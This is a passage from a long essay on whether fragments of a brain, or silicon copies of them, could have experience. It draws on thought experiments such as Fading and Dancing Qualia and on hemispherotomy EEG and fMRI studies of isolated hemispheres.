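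He also doesn't consider that experience could change without becoming a smaller version of what it was. A person who lost all awareness of color might see a black-and-white scene rather than the original scene with something left out. We can conclude that the remaining experience is fragmentary only if we also assume that each part of the brain makes the same contribution whatever happens to its neighbors.

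### Beliefs about vision without a visual system

Suppose a woman is looking at a green light when surgeons remove her visual system, and the rest of her brain keeps receiving the usual signals. Mallah thinks she still believes she sees green. Nothing has changed in her belief center, if she has one, but what makes activity there a belief about seeing green rather than about something else?

The content of her belief may depend on the history of this activity. For years green things caused it through her visual system, and surgery doesn't change that, so she would keep the belief. Alternatively, the content may depend on what the activity is connected to now, in which case the belief is in doubt as soon as the visual system is removed. Most of us would probably say that she still has it, at least for the first few seconds. There would be much less reason to attribute beliefs about vision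 to identical tissue that had never been connected to an eye.

Mallah also assumes that surgeons could remove vision without affecting the belief that the light is green. If that judgment takes place partly in visual areas, the belief and the experience would go together, as Chalmers said they would in Bishop's robot. The thought experiment can't settle whether they do, because that is a question about the brain.

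Real patients can hold false beliefs of this kind. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, yet insist that they can see. Chalmers attributes such cases to impaired reasoning, but Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why unnoticed blindness in Joe should be much harder to accept. The woman with the green light makes this more difficult to explain, because her reasoning is intact and she draws the right conclusion from misleading signals.

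Chalmers could reply that she is hardly a fully functioning subject, since she has no visual system. He notes that experience also fades in everyday life, as when someone falls asleep, but that the person's functioning changes with it. Her loss fits this pattern because a large part of her brain has stopped working, whereas every part of Joe still does its job. Removing part of a brain is therefore not a clear precedent for the mistake Chalmers finds so implausible in Joe.

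This reply is fair, but it is open to Block's charge of begging the question. People usually judge their experience correctly because their judgments depend on signals from the areas that produce the experience. If the signals come from somewhere else, the judgments can be wrong. Someone who thinks that only living tissue has experience will say that Joe's judgments, like the woman's, depend on signals from somewhere else, in his case the chips.

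### The holist reply

Mogensen's view of the brain offers a different objection to Mallah. Phenomenal holism is the theory that the sound of a voice or an ache in the knee is conscious only because it belongs to a person's total experience at that moment. Mogensen adds that a total experience is a pattern of brain activity that binds together many groups of neurons. It follows that the activity of any one group, such as the neurons that encode sound, produces no experience by itself. He calls this neural holism.

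He needs neural holism to deal with an objection to his own account of silicon replacement. Suppose surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons first. If the remaining neurons still produced their usual experiences, Joe would hear and feel normally but see nothing, and he would fail to notice. Chalmers could call this absurd. Neural holism rules the case out, because the remaining neurons produce no experience unless the overarching pattern still counts as brain activity. Joe has the whole experience if the pattern counts and none if it doesn't, and if it is vague whether the pattern counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience.

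Mogensen's view would undercut Mallah's reasoning about removal, though Mogensen doesn't discuss removal himself. Mallah supposes that the areas responsible for hearing still provide it because they are still doing what they always did. A holist would answer that those areas never provided hearing on their own.

Holism allows some experience to survive the first cut. People with damaged visual cortex are conscious, and Mogensen explains that their remaining brain activity forms an overarching pattern with coherent content that lacks visual information. Mallah's partial brain falls between blindness and silicon replacement, because it has lost the tissue for vision but the rest still works with the products of vision. A holist could say that the remaining pattern is coherent enough for an experience without sight, or that it depends too heavily on something outside the brain to support one.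 Either way, experience would end well before the last neuron was gone, and a small piece of visual cortex would have no experience of its own, even if its inputs were faithfully maintained.

In his 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need to assume holism "the greatest weakness of the proposed response". He left that sentence out of the version published in 2025, but he concedes there that people can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories. In support of holism, he points out that it would explain why everything a person experiences at one time belongs to a single overall experience, and that Chalmers himself accepts a form of it. But some leading theories contradict holism. On Victor Lamme's theory, for example, local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience.

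Accepting a local theory creates a problem for Chalmers, because local visual activity might produce experiences that the person can't report. People could then be mistaken about their experience even when nothing is wrong with them, and the Fading Qualia argument relies on the assumption that they can't be. So the theories most favorable to experience in an isolated piece of cortex also weaken one of the main arguments that a silicon copy of it would have the same experience. Mogensen mentions a possible way around this, since some philosophers reject holism for reasons unrelated to local theories.

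### The idle circuit in Dancing Qualia

Chalmers's second thought experiment, Dancing Qualia, contains a partial duplicate, although he doesn't treat it as one. The silicon backup circuit is already in his head before anyone flips the switch. In the main version, its inputs are connected the whole time, so its state matches that of the neural circuit it backs up. Only its outputs are disconnected. It therefore implements the same part of his brain as the neural circuit does.

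Chalmers says that adding the backup does not change what he experiences. It has no effect on his processing, and in that respect "I might as well have eaten it." This seems right about his own experience, but it leaves open whether the circuit has an experience of its own. If it did, he would never find out, because nothing that happens in the circuit can affect the parts of him that think and speak.

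Taken by themselves, the two circuits are isomorphs, so the principle implies that both have the same kind of experience, or both have none. A holist would say that the idle circuit has none and begins to contribute as soon as its outputs are attached. This isn't absurd, because belonging to a larger system is a relation to other things, which can change while the inside of the circuit stays the same. On a local theory, his head might contain a second experience of red that isn't his, even before the outputs are attached.

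The working circuit affects the rest of the brain, which affects it in return. The idle backup also receives its inputs from a living brain rather than a recording, but those inputs respond to the working circuit, not to the backup. If one component of the backup misfired, its inputs would not change as a result. Someone who thinks that experience requires a complete loop through the rest of the brain can therefore deny that the backup has any. Chalmers also mentions a version in which the backup's inputs are disconnected too. The backup would then no longer track the neural circuit, so the two fragments would not even be isomorphic.

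If the idle circuit does have experience, is there now more experience of red than before? Nick Bostrom has raised this kind of question about partly duplicated brains. The Dancing Qualia argument can't be used to answer it, because that argument depends on what the person would notice, and the person notices nothing about a circuit that has no effect on him.

### Scattered and replayed brains

Arnold Zuboff's short story "The Story of a Brain" goes further than Mallah, because nobody discards any of the brain. Scientists keep a man's brain alive and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. Then they divide it and move the pieces apart, eventually down to single neurons, while keeping each piece firing exactly as it would have in the whole brain. As long as the separated pieces still exchange signals, the brain has the same causal organization as before, and the principle of organizational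 invariance implies that distance makes no difference to experience. Once devices supply each piece with the signals it would have received, the pieces no longer affect one another. All the original activity continues, but the scattered brain is now a collection of partial duplicates with replayed boundaries.

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, a 2022 paper by the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum, updates the story with extrapolated versions of laboratory techniques. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every action potential (the electrical spike by which a neuron signals) in her brain. The experimenters then play the recording back into all her neurons with a voltage clamp, an amplifier that forces a cell's voltage to follow a command and overrides input from neighboring cells. Researchers have already done this on a small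 scale at a giant synapse in the squid, where the receiving cell responded to a replayed spike almost exactly as it had to the original. During the replay the participant presses the button again, because the machine is driving her motor neurons too.

Anyone who says she sees green during the replay has to consider two further steps. First, the experimenters use light to block every synapse in her brain. This changes none of the firing, because the clamp was already overriding the synapses. They then cut out her visual cortex and continue the replay in both the cortex and the rest of the brain. If she still sees green, she would also have to be conscious if they kept cutting until her neurons were scattered far apart. The table shows what each step leaves in place and who could say that her experience ends at that step.

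| Step | What stays the same | Who could say that experience ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Replay into every neuron | Firing, synapses and anatomy | Those who think neurons must affect one another, as in integrated information theory |
| Block every synapse | Firing and anatomy | Those who think chemical processes at the synapse matter in themselves |
| Remove the visual cortex | Firing | Those who identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field |

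Gidon and colleagues find that several well-known theories, including Lamme's and their own, give no reason to think experience ends at any step. Lamme's theory, for example, emphasizes feedback between cortical areas, but if feedback matters only because of the firing it causes, a machine can cause the same firing. To deny that a scattered brain is conscious, supporters of these theories would have to add that causal connections matter in themselves, or that the brain's physical structure does, and explain why.

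One argument for activity is an analogy with other organs. If a machine replayed the muscle contractions and enzyme secretions of a stomach, the stomach would digest food, and a replayed heart would pump blood. Gidon and colleagues ask why consciousness should be different. One answer is Chalmers's contrast between digestion, which depends on chemistry, and experience, which in his view depends on causal organization. A replayed stomach still has the right chemistry, but a replayed brain has lost its causal organization, because changing the state of one clamped neuron would have no effect on the others. The principle therefore implies neither that the participant sees green nor that she sees nothing.

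The activity view also has a serious difficulty. If neurons can jointly produce an experience at any distance and without affecting one another, nothing determines which neurons belong together. The billions of people alive presumably have enough neurons firing at the right moments to match almost any short stretch of one person's brain activity. Either those scattered neurons produce an additional experience, or some further condition excludes them. The obvious candidate is a requirement that the neurons be causally connected.

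A supporter of the causal view has to explain how the participant's experience can disappear when every neuron is firing just as before. Mallah's argument suggests an explanation in which the experimenters clamp her neurons one at a time. A clamped neuron affects its free neighbors just as a missing one would if its signals were supplied from outside, so the free neurons form a partial brain that shrinks with each clamp. Her experience could become more and more partial and disappear when too few free neurons remained. This also explains how replaying one small area could be harmless while replaying a whole brain was not.

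Gidon and colleagues derive a practical prediction from the causal view. Electrodes in the visual cortex already allow some blind people to see shapes and colors. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, a prosthesis that controls too much of the cortex must start to reduce the experience it is supposed to provide. They also describe whole-brain replay as a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether activity or causal connection matters for experience.

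The result probably could not be decisive. In a full replay, the participant presses the button whether or not she sees anything. If the experimenters clamped only her visual cortex, the rest of her brain would be free to answer questions, but it would receive the same signals as when she really saw the light, so she would sincerely say that she saw green. She would also remember seeing green if the replay left the same traces in her memory.

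## What happens in a hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain?

In Mallah's thought experiment, the remaining tissue keeps receiving every signal that the missing pieces would have sent. Surgeons can't arrange that, but they do sometimes leave a large piece of human cortex alive with almost no signals coming in. They do this in a hemispherotomy, an operation usually performed on children with severe epilepsy that starts in one hemisphere and doesn't respond to drugs. The surgeon cuts the nerve fibers that connect the diseased hemisphere to the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex). The hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply, because removing it causes more complications.

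Patients often do well after surgery that disconnects one hemisphere. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a teenager who attended an ordinary high school after the operation and spoke three languages. He was clearly conscious, and so are people who have lost a whole hemisphere, so one hemisphere with its usual connections is enough for consciousness. But the isolated hemisphere can't control any muscles or answer questions, so nothing he says or does can reveal whether it has experiences too.

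A hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain is the closest real case to a large isolated fragment of a human brain. It developed as part of a human brain, with a body and a world to interact with, and it still contains much ordinary cortical wiring. Split-brain surgery, by contrast, separates the hemispheres from each other but leaves both connected to the body, and a cerebral organoid has never belonged to a person. In terms of the four-component brain, the surgeon keeps A and B and holds C and D at 0. However, some patients keep the input from the olfactory bulb, which carries information about smells, and a few links may remain through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves.

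### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) whether a hemisphere like this could be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input from the world or the body and cannot be expressed in movement.

Some patients come close to the isolation of a disconnected hemisphere. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, patients become completely paralyzed and lose much of their sensation. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while paralyzed. People under the anesthetic ketamine can have intense dreams during surgery. We know about these experiences because the patients recover and describe them, which an isolated hemisphere will never do.

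Bayne and colleagues therefore propose examining the activity inside the hemisphere. One of their preferred measures is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A researcher stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse, records the electrical response through the scalp and calculates how complex it is. The score is low if the response stays near the point of stimulation or spreads as one uniform wave, and high if areas respond differently while still influencing one another, as happens in people who are awake or dreaming.

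In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), Cecconi, Laureys and Annen objected that a measure validated on whole people may mean something else in isolated tissue. A temperature of 40°C, for example, is normal for a bird but shows that a resting woman is ill. Slices of visual cortex in a dish score 0.2 on a version of the PCI, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but nobody knows what it indicates in a slice. To find the right threshold for a new kind of system, researchers would need an independent sign of when it is conscious, and a true island gives none. Cecconi and colleagues also doubted that complexity is enough for experience, since an unconscious network might be complex.

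In reply to Cecconi and colleagues, Bayne and colleagues accepted that scores from slices and from people aren't directly comparable, because the techniques and scales differ. But they pointed out that anyone who thinks animals are conscious also relies on signs that scientists first validated in humans. They added that a measure can be a sign of consciousness without defining it, just as crying is a sign of pain.

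The comparison with animals is limited because an animal's behavior provides a separate check on what its brain activity suggests. Still, the calibration problem is less serious for an isolated hemisphere than for a slice or an organoid, because the hemisphere is human tissue of nearly the usual size and researchers can compare its activity before and after surgery. Researchers have not yet reported a PCI score for an isolated hemisphere, partly because stimulating an epilepsy-prone brain is risky, so the evidence so far comes from recordings of spontaneous activity.

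### The spectral exponent

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, relied mainly on a measure called the spectral exponent. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltage changes at the scalp, which are a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations. The slow ones usually have more power, and power P falls with frequency f roughly as

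P(f) = c × f^β.

The spectral exponent is β, which is negative. If we plot the logarithm of power against the logarithm of frequency, we get a roughly straight line with slope β. Activity at 10 cycles per second (10 Hz) has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 Hz if the exponent is −2, and a thousandth if it is −3, so a more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates more. The exponent is useful for studying a hemisphere that has lost some of its cortex, because if damaged tissue produced a weaker signal at every frequency equally, c would fall but β would stay the same.

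The slope may reflect the balance between excitation and inhibition in the cortex. According to *Modality-specific tracking of attention and sensory statistics* (2021), the anesthetic propofol increases inhibition and should make the spectrum steeper, while ketamine increases excitation and should make it flatter. That paper uses the opposite sign for the exponent.

Researchers can also use anesthesia to test whether the exponent follows experience or only responsiveness, since people may dream while unresponsive. The table combines findings from two 2026 reviews, *Dreaming during anaesthesia* and *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*.

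| Drug | People who reported dreams on waking | Slow-wave power | PCI | Spectral exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0 of 6 | Increased | Low | Much more negative than in waking |
| Xenon | 0 of 6 | Increased | Low | Much more negative than in waking |
| Ketamine | 6 of 6 | Increased | High | Close to the waking value |

Slow-wave power rose under all three drugs, including the one that made everyone dream, so a rise in slow waves alone is an unreliable sign of unconsciousness. The exponent was more reliable, though the sample was small, with six people per drug. Other researchers have found that the exponent also usually distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep and after brain injury.

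### Ten children before and after surgery

Colombo and colleagues searched the records of a Milan hospital for children who had been free of disabling seizures since surgery and had usable EEGs from before and after it. They found ten, aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the back part of one hemisphere in the other three. The second recording was made an average of 20 months after surgery. The children were awake during the recordings, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The researchers discarded every stretch with epileptic discharges, so their results describe the isolated cortex only between discharges.

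After surgery, slow waves below 2 Hz became prominent over the isolated cortex, and their power increased in all ten children. The spectral exponent also became more negative in all ten, reaching values that earlier studies had found in deep anesthesia and the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness.

Colombo and colleagues then compared the children with 44 others who had no neurological abnormality and whose EEGs covered both waking and sleep. The connected hemispheres had exponents close to waking values. The isolated hemispheres had exponents between those of N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten were outside the waking range, and the tenth was lower than all but one of the waking values. Each child therefore had one hemisphere that was awake and another that had been in a state resembling deep sleep for up to three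 years.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated hemisphere's EEG slowed mainly because the hemisphere had lost its input from below the cortex. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the other hemisphere, but it kept its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and its EEG didn't slow significantly. With only ten children, the study could have missed a small effect on the connected side, and slow-wave power did rise a little there in nine of them. But the exponent on that side showed no consistent change, falling in five of the ten. Evidence from split-brain patients supports the same explanation. According to *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* (2020), losing the links between the hemispheres in adulthood is not enough to let one hemisphere sleep without the other.

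The isolated cortex was not asleep in the ordinary sense. It had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity generated by the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal deep sleep. Seth, who worked on the study, said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that the state can't really be called sleep, because the brain coordinates sleep carefully and the thalamus does much of the coordinating. Marcello Massimini, the senior author, thinks the cortex produces slow waves by default whenever it is disconnected.

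### Networks that survive isolation

Brain scans offer more support for the idea that a disconnected hemisphere could be an island of awareness. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen. When activity in two areas rises and falls together, researchers treat the areas as parts of one network. The default-mode network becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about the future, so it is an obvious place to look for experience in a hemisphere that can't perceive anything.

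Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, 2026) scanned 26 patients after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy controls. They could analyze the isolated hemisphere in only eight patients, because in the others the damage covered too much of the default-mode network. They chose a point in the precuneus, an area near the midline at the back of the brain, and measured how closely activity elsewhere followed activity at that point.

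In the isolated hemispheres, activity at this point rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, much as it did in controls. It did not correlate significantly with activity in the connected hemisphere. In healthy brains, other areas also become less active as the default-mode network becomes more active, and these negative correlations were significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. In the two patients with available scans from before surgery, the original network had split into two separate halves, although one patient's isolated half no longer showed the prefrontal link five months after the operation.

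Bauer and colleagues describe default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and say that the loss of negative correlations would suggest that any consciousness present is at a reduced level. Default-mode activity may not even be necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, as Colombo and colleagues point out. They also note that the network can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anesthesia.

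Signals from the connected hemisphere could also have leaked into the isolated one, because the analysis blurs each scan slightly and the main areas of the network lie close to the midline. The lack of a significant correlation between the hemispheres makes heavy leakage unlikely, but eight patients are too few to rule out a small amount.

Blauwblomme and colleagues found another source of misleading signals, a large vein. They studied two patients, the teenager and a younger boy. The younger boy's isolated hemisphere seemed connected to his cerebellum, even though the surgeon had cut every pathway between them. The apparent connection vanished when the researchers removed the vein's signal. The networks within the isolated hemispheres remained after this correction, although average blood flow there was only 37 percent of the control value in the teenager and 76 percent in the younger boy.

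They also tried to classify how conscious each of the teenager's hemispheres was. They trained a program on scans of 45 brain-injured adults, of whom 26 were minimally conscious (they showed some purposeful responses) and 19 were in a vegetative state. The program's probability for "minimally conscious" was 0.96 for the connected hemisphere and 0.65 for the isolated one.

These numbers are hard to interpret. The program had no better category for the boy's connected hemisphere than "minimally conscious," a poor description of someone who speaks three languages. Blauwblomme and colleagues place the isolated hemisphere closer to the vegetative patients, although 0.65 still favors "minimally conscious." They call the result indicative and note that the program was trained on a very different group of people. At most, the result suggests that the isolated hemisphere resembled a conscious brain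 less than the connected one did.

### How much the slow waves prove

The scans and the EEGs are compatible. A sleeping cortex can keep its networks, so a hemisphere in a sleep-like state could well have the positive correlations that Bauer and colleagues found. Colombo and colleagues note that stroke patients often have both slow waves and a loss of negative correlations. But the two teams studied different patients, so the idea that both findings reflect one underlying state is still a guess.

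The EEG deserves more weight because it records electrical activity directly and because there is a plausible reason why slow waves would interfere with experience. During each wave, many cortical neurons briefly fall silent, which interrupts the long chains of interaction that seem to occur in conscious brains. This interruption is also why PCI tends to be low when slow waves are present.

People do sometimes have experiences in deep sleep, though. In the studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, 12 to 45 percent of people woken from non-REM sleep described a dream, and 22 to 50 percent reported no experience. The rest thought they had been dreaming but couldn't say about what. In the deepest stage, N3, about 70 percent reported no experience. So even if the isolated hemisphere were in exactly the same state as a sleeper's brain, we couldn't be sure that it experienced nothing.

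Slow waves can also occur in people who are wide awake. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* (Frohlich, Bird and colleagues, 2020) describes children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, who act deliberately while their EEGs show the large slow waves typical of unconsciousness. Some drugs have a similar effect, according to the review *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations* (2023). Massimini told Scientific American that slow waves are a proxy for unconsciousness, "but that's not watertight". These exceptions show that slow waves don't rule out experience. But they all involve hemispheres still connected to the brainstem and thalamus, so they are only weak evidence that a hemisphere without those connections has any experience.

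The isolated tissue was diseased before surgery, and its exponent was already close to the values for N1, the lightest stage of sleep, perhaps because of malformed cortex or scarring. The large drop after surgery suggests that isolation caused most of the further slowing, but nobody knows whether a healthy hemisphere would slow as much. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area that was more active than its surroundings. In one patient with an isolated piece of frontal lobe, however, electrodes inside the brain recorded a local pattern of long silences that normally occurs only in very deep anesthesia or coma.

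Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced, which is the most reasonable reading of the evidence. The calibration objection doesn't overturn it. Cecconi and colleagues showed that a threshold can fail to carry over to a very different system, but here the same tissue went from near-waking values to those of deep sleep. Someone who thinks the isolated cortex remained fully conscious would have to explain why a change that usually accompanies loss of consciousness didn't do so here.

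### Arousal from below the cortex

The brainstem keeps the cortex awake by releasing chemicals that make its neurons more excitable, and the thalamus helps coordinate their activity. Neuroscientists often say that these structures enable consciousness. Bayne and colleagues point out that this could mean two things. Subcortical input might cause consciousness as lightning causes a forest fire. Just as a cigarette could have started the same fire, electrical or chemical stimulation might in principle wake an isolated hemisphere. Alternatively, activity below the cortex might be part of the physical basis of consciousness. An isolated hemisphere would then lack experience however active it became, though a whole brain kept alive outside the body might still have some.

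Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem might only need to keep cortical neurons excitable, while some parts of the thalamus might be essential components because they connect distant areas of cortex.

Some researchers give the deep brain an even larger role and think the roots of experience lie there, as Cottier (2026) reports in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?* Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, describes two neuroscientists' argument that the brainstem is the seat of raw consciousness. They observe that stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. This is some reason to look for the source of pain outside the cortex, but it is weaker evidence about the source of sight and hearing. The lights and sounds also don't show that the cortex can produce experience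 alone, since the people who reported them had working brainstems.

The slow waves can't show whether subcortical input is only a cause of consciousness or subcortical activity is part of its basis. On the first account, a hemisphere without that input lacks experience because it is in the wrong state, and on the second, because a component is missing. Both accounts predict little or no experience in the children's isolated hemispheres. Their predictions differ only for an isolated hemisphere that someone has woken.

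### What a copy of the wiring would match

Losing input from below the cortex changes the state of a fragment as well as its extent. We can write the rule for each neuron i in a hemisphere as

sᵢ′ = fᵢ(s, u, m),

where s lists the current states of all the neurons in the hemisphere, u the detailed signals from the senses and from other parts of the brain, and m the arousal signals that affect excitability. Both u and m are boundary inputs. Hemispherotomy takes both away, and with m at zero the same neurons settle into slow waves.

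The size of the isolated tissue also affects its state. Bayne and colleagues describe animal experiments in which researchers cut small slabs of cortex off from the rest of the brain. A slab measuring 10 by 6 millimeters produced only a burst of activity about every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimeters, about the size of a single fold of cortex, produced continuous slow waves at around 1 Hz, presumably because it had more neurons to excite one another. A small fragment may therefore behave differently from the same patch of tissue within a larger fragment, apart from any effect of arousal.

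Suppose an engineer builds a silicon copy of a healthy hemisphere from a complete map of its wiring. The map shows which neurons affect which, but it doesn't specify m. If the engineer supplies neither u nor m, the copy should fall into slow waves. Its living counterpart is then a newly isolated hemisphere. The principle of organizational invariance, which compares systems only when they are in corresponding states, implies that the two have the same experience or both have none. The evidence from hemispherotomy suggests that they would have little or no experience.

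The engineer could instead set m to its waking level and leave u at zero. That copy would be more like the cortex of someone dreaming, which is active with little input from the senses. Or the engineer could replay both u and m from a recording of a waking brain, making the copy a counterpart of Mallah's partial brain. The copies share the same wiring, but the principle matches each with a different living system. The children's EEGs are direct evidence only about the copy without arousal.

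Supplying m may take more than a constant setting. The brainstem's chemical signals are fairly diffuse, so a constant setting might imitate them well enough for a short time. But the thalamus and cortex continually respond to each other, and no constant setting can reproduce that loop. Neurons also adapt when they lose their inputs, so after several years of isolation the rules fᵢ may have changed as well as the state. A copy of a healthy hemisphere with its inputs switched off might therefore not match a hemisphere that surgeons had isolated years earlier.

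An isolated hemisphere's sleep-like state is weak evidence that fragments in general lack experience. Whole brains also lose consciousness when brainstem damage cuts off arousal, and that doesn't show that whole brains can't be conscious. Restoring the missing arousal artificially would be a better test, and Bayne and colleagues suggest it might bring back some form of consciousness. If the hemisphere's activity then became as complex as a dreaming brain's, the case for an island of awareness would be much stronger, although the hemisphere still couldn't report any experience.

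## Which parts of a brain might be enough for experience?

Whether an isolated hemisphere would experience anything if someone woke it depends on which parts of a brain are enough for experience, and theories of consciousness disagree widely about this. On some, a patch of visual cortex would be enough. Others require a network spanning much of the cortex, or the brainstem, or a living body.

Without a theory of consciousness, matching a brain area's activity to an experience doesn't show that the area is enough for that experience. For example, the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds strongly when people look at faces. Even if its activity matches their experience of faces perfectly, it doesn't follow that a working copy of the area, in the same state as the original, would see a face.

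### Core and total correlates

A neural correlate of consciousness is, roughly, the smallest neural system whose state is sufficient for a particular experience. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, points out that this definition depends heavily on what "sufficient" means. One of his examples comes from experiments in which Nikos Logothetis and colleagues showed monkeys a different pattern in each eye. People shown two patterns this way usually see one at a time, alternating between them. The monkeys pressed bars to report which one they saw. In the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, many neurons kept responding to the pattern the monkey didn't report. In the inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, almost all the neurons that respond to the reported pattern fired, and almost none of those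 that respond to the other pattern did.

These results make the inferior temporal cortex a good candidate for a correlate of what the monkey sees. But Chalmers notes that hardly anyone thinks this cortex would see a pattern if someone cut it out, put it in a jar and set it to the right state. The correlation holds only while the rest of the brain works more or less normally. He therefore distinguishes the core correlate, which is the part whose state varies with the content of the experience, from the total correlate, which includes everything the experience requires and so is sufficient by itself.

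The inference about the face area holds only if the area is a total correlate of experience, meaning that its activity is sufficient for the experience, but it is only a core correlate. Organizational invariance implies only that a copy of the area would have whatever experience the original would have in isolation, which may be none.

Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, applies the distinction to seeing motion. The core correlate is probably activity in the brain area MT/V5. People with damage there on both sides of the brain can't see movement, and a magnetic pulse to the area makes people see moving flashes of light. Even within a working brain, activity in MT/V5 alone may not be enough. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh gave people a pulse to MT/V5 and then one to V1. When the second pulse came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the first, people said the flashes were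 mostly stationary. Signals take about that long to travel from MT/V5 back to V1, so the experience of motion seems to depend on a loop between the two areas. Block adds that nobody would expect this loop to produce an experience of motion if it were isolated in a bottle, and that nobody knows exactly which other areas it needs.

To find a total correlate, researchers would have to remove parts of a brain and find out what experience remained. Block suggests that removing the areas that make information available for reasoning, memory and report might not change the experience much. He describes monkeys in which Nakamura and Mishkin removed the frontal, parietal and upper temporal cortex of one hemisphere, leaving its visual system intact, and cut off visual input to the other hemisphere. The monkeys didn't respond to what was in front of them, at least for a time. But if the damaged hemisphere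 still had its limbic system, which handles emotion, they moved their eyes and heads as though they were looking around, whereas monkeys without V1 just stare. These movements fit Block's suggestion, but visual areas might guide the eyes without producing any experience, and the monkeys still had a brainstem and most of another hemisphere.

Results from different patients are also hard to combine. Suppose one person sees faces normally without area X and another does so without area Y. We can't conclude that a brain without both would see faces, because each area might take over when the other is missing. If we removed every area that some patient has managed without, what remained might not be enough for experience.

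Because experiments mostly reveal core correlates, any estimate of the smallest sufficient fragment has to come from a theory.

### Local circuits

Semir Zeki's theory allows for experience in some of the smallest parts of a brain. He proposes that individual visual areas produce "micro-consciousnesses" of the features they handle, such as color or motion. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, summarize an argument for this based on Moutoussis and Zeki's experiments in the 1990s. People become aware of an object's color and its motion at slightly different moments, and the two experiences reflect activity in different regions. If each region produces its own experience in its own time, a central system doesn't have to combine color and motion before a person experiences either.

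On Zeki's theory, a single working visual area might be enough for experience. However, the timing evidence comes from people with whole brains, in which both areas have their normal support. It fits Zeki's theory, but it fits equally well if the two areas are core correlates that share the same background conditions and would produce no experience in isolation.

According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience requires signals to travel back and forth between brain areas. Lamme defends the theory in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which brings together defenders of five theories. When a person looks at something, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, which extract colors, shapes and even faces in roughly the first 100 milliseconds. Lamme argues that this forward sweep is unconscious however far it travels.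 Neurons in higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and in his view these local exchanges are enough for experience. If the exchanges spread to frontal areas, the person can also remember and report what they saw.

Lamme uses faces as an example. The fusiform face area responds to faces that people don't consciously see, and people see a face only when that area interacts with lower visual areas. If he is right, a copy of the face area alone would lack even the core correlate. A copy of several connected visual areas would be a much better candidate, and it wouldn't need frontal cortex, attention or any ability to report. It would presumably need arousal, since anesthesia disrupts the feedback the theory requires.

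Lamme used to think that experience required feedback to reach V1, but he has dropped that condition. Mudrik and colleagues ask whether feedback between V1 and its neighbor V2 would be enough, or whether it must involve the whole visual system, and the theory doesn't specify. Lamme concedes that the theory needs some refinement, because neurons also exchange signals in the spinal cord and in deeply unconscious brains. Until he adds a condition that excludes these cases, we can't use the theory to determine how small a piece of visual cortex could be enough for experience.

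Lamme's theory requires a copy to have feedback inside it. Doerig and colleagues point out that a network without feedback can match the inputs and outputs of a recurrent network to any desired accuracy. If such a network were implanted in a patient's visual cortex, the patient would behave normally and report no change, but Lamme's theory implies that the implant would contribute no visual experience. They conclude that experiments can't test theories like Lamme's. The example doesn't bear on organizational invariance, because a network without feedback is not an isomorph of the cortex it replaces.

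### The global workspace

Most of what a brain does is unconscious, including much of its reading, calculation and control of movement. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-distance connections amplifies it and broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once. Stanislas Dehaene, who presents the theory in Mudrik and colleagues, describes the start of a broadcast as an "ignition", in which activity in the network rises abruptly and then holds steady for 100 to 200 milliseconds.

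Dehaene infers from recordings in monkeys that the visual areas can't be the basis of seeing. The monkeys were looking for a faint dot, and their visual areas responded strongly whether they reported the dot or missed it. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex became strongly active only when the monkeys reported a dot, sometimes when there wasn't one. Lamme would reply that the prefrontal activity reflects reporting, and that a monkey might briefly see a dot it doesn't report.

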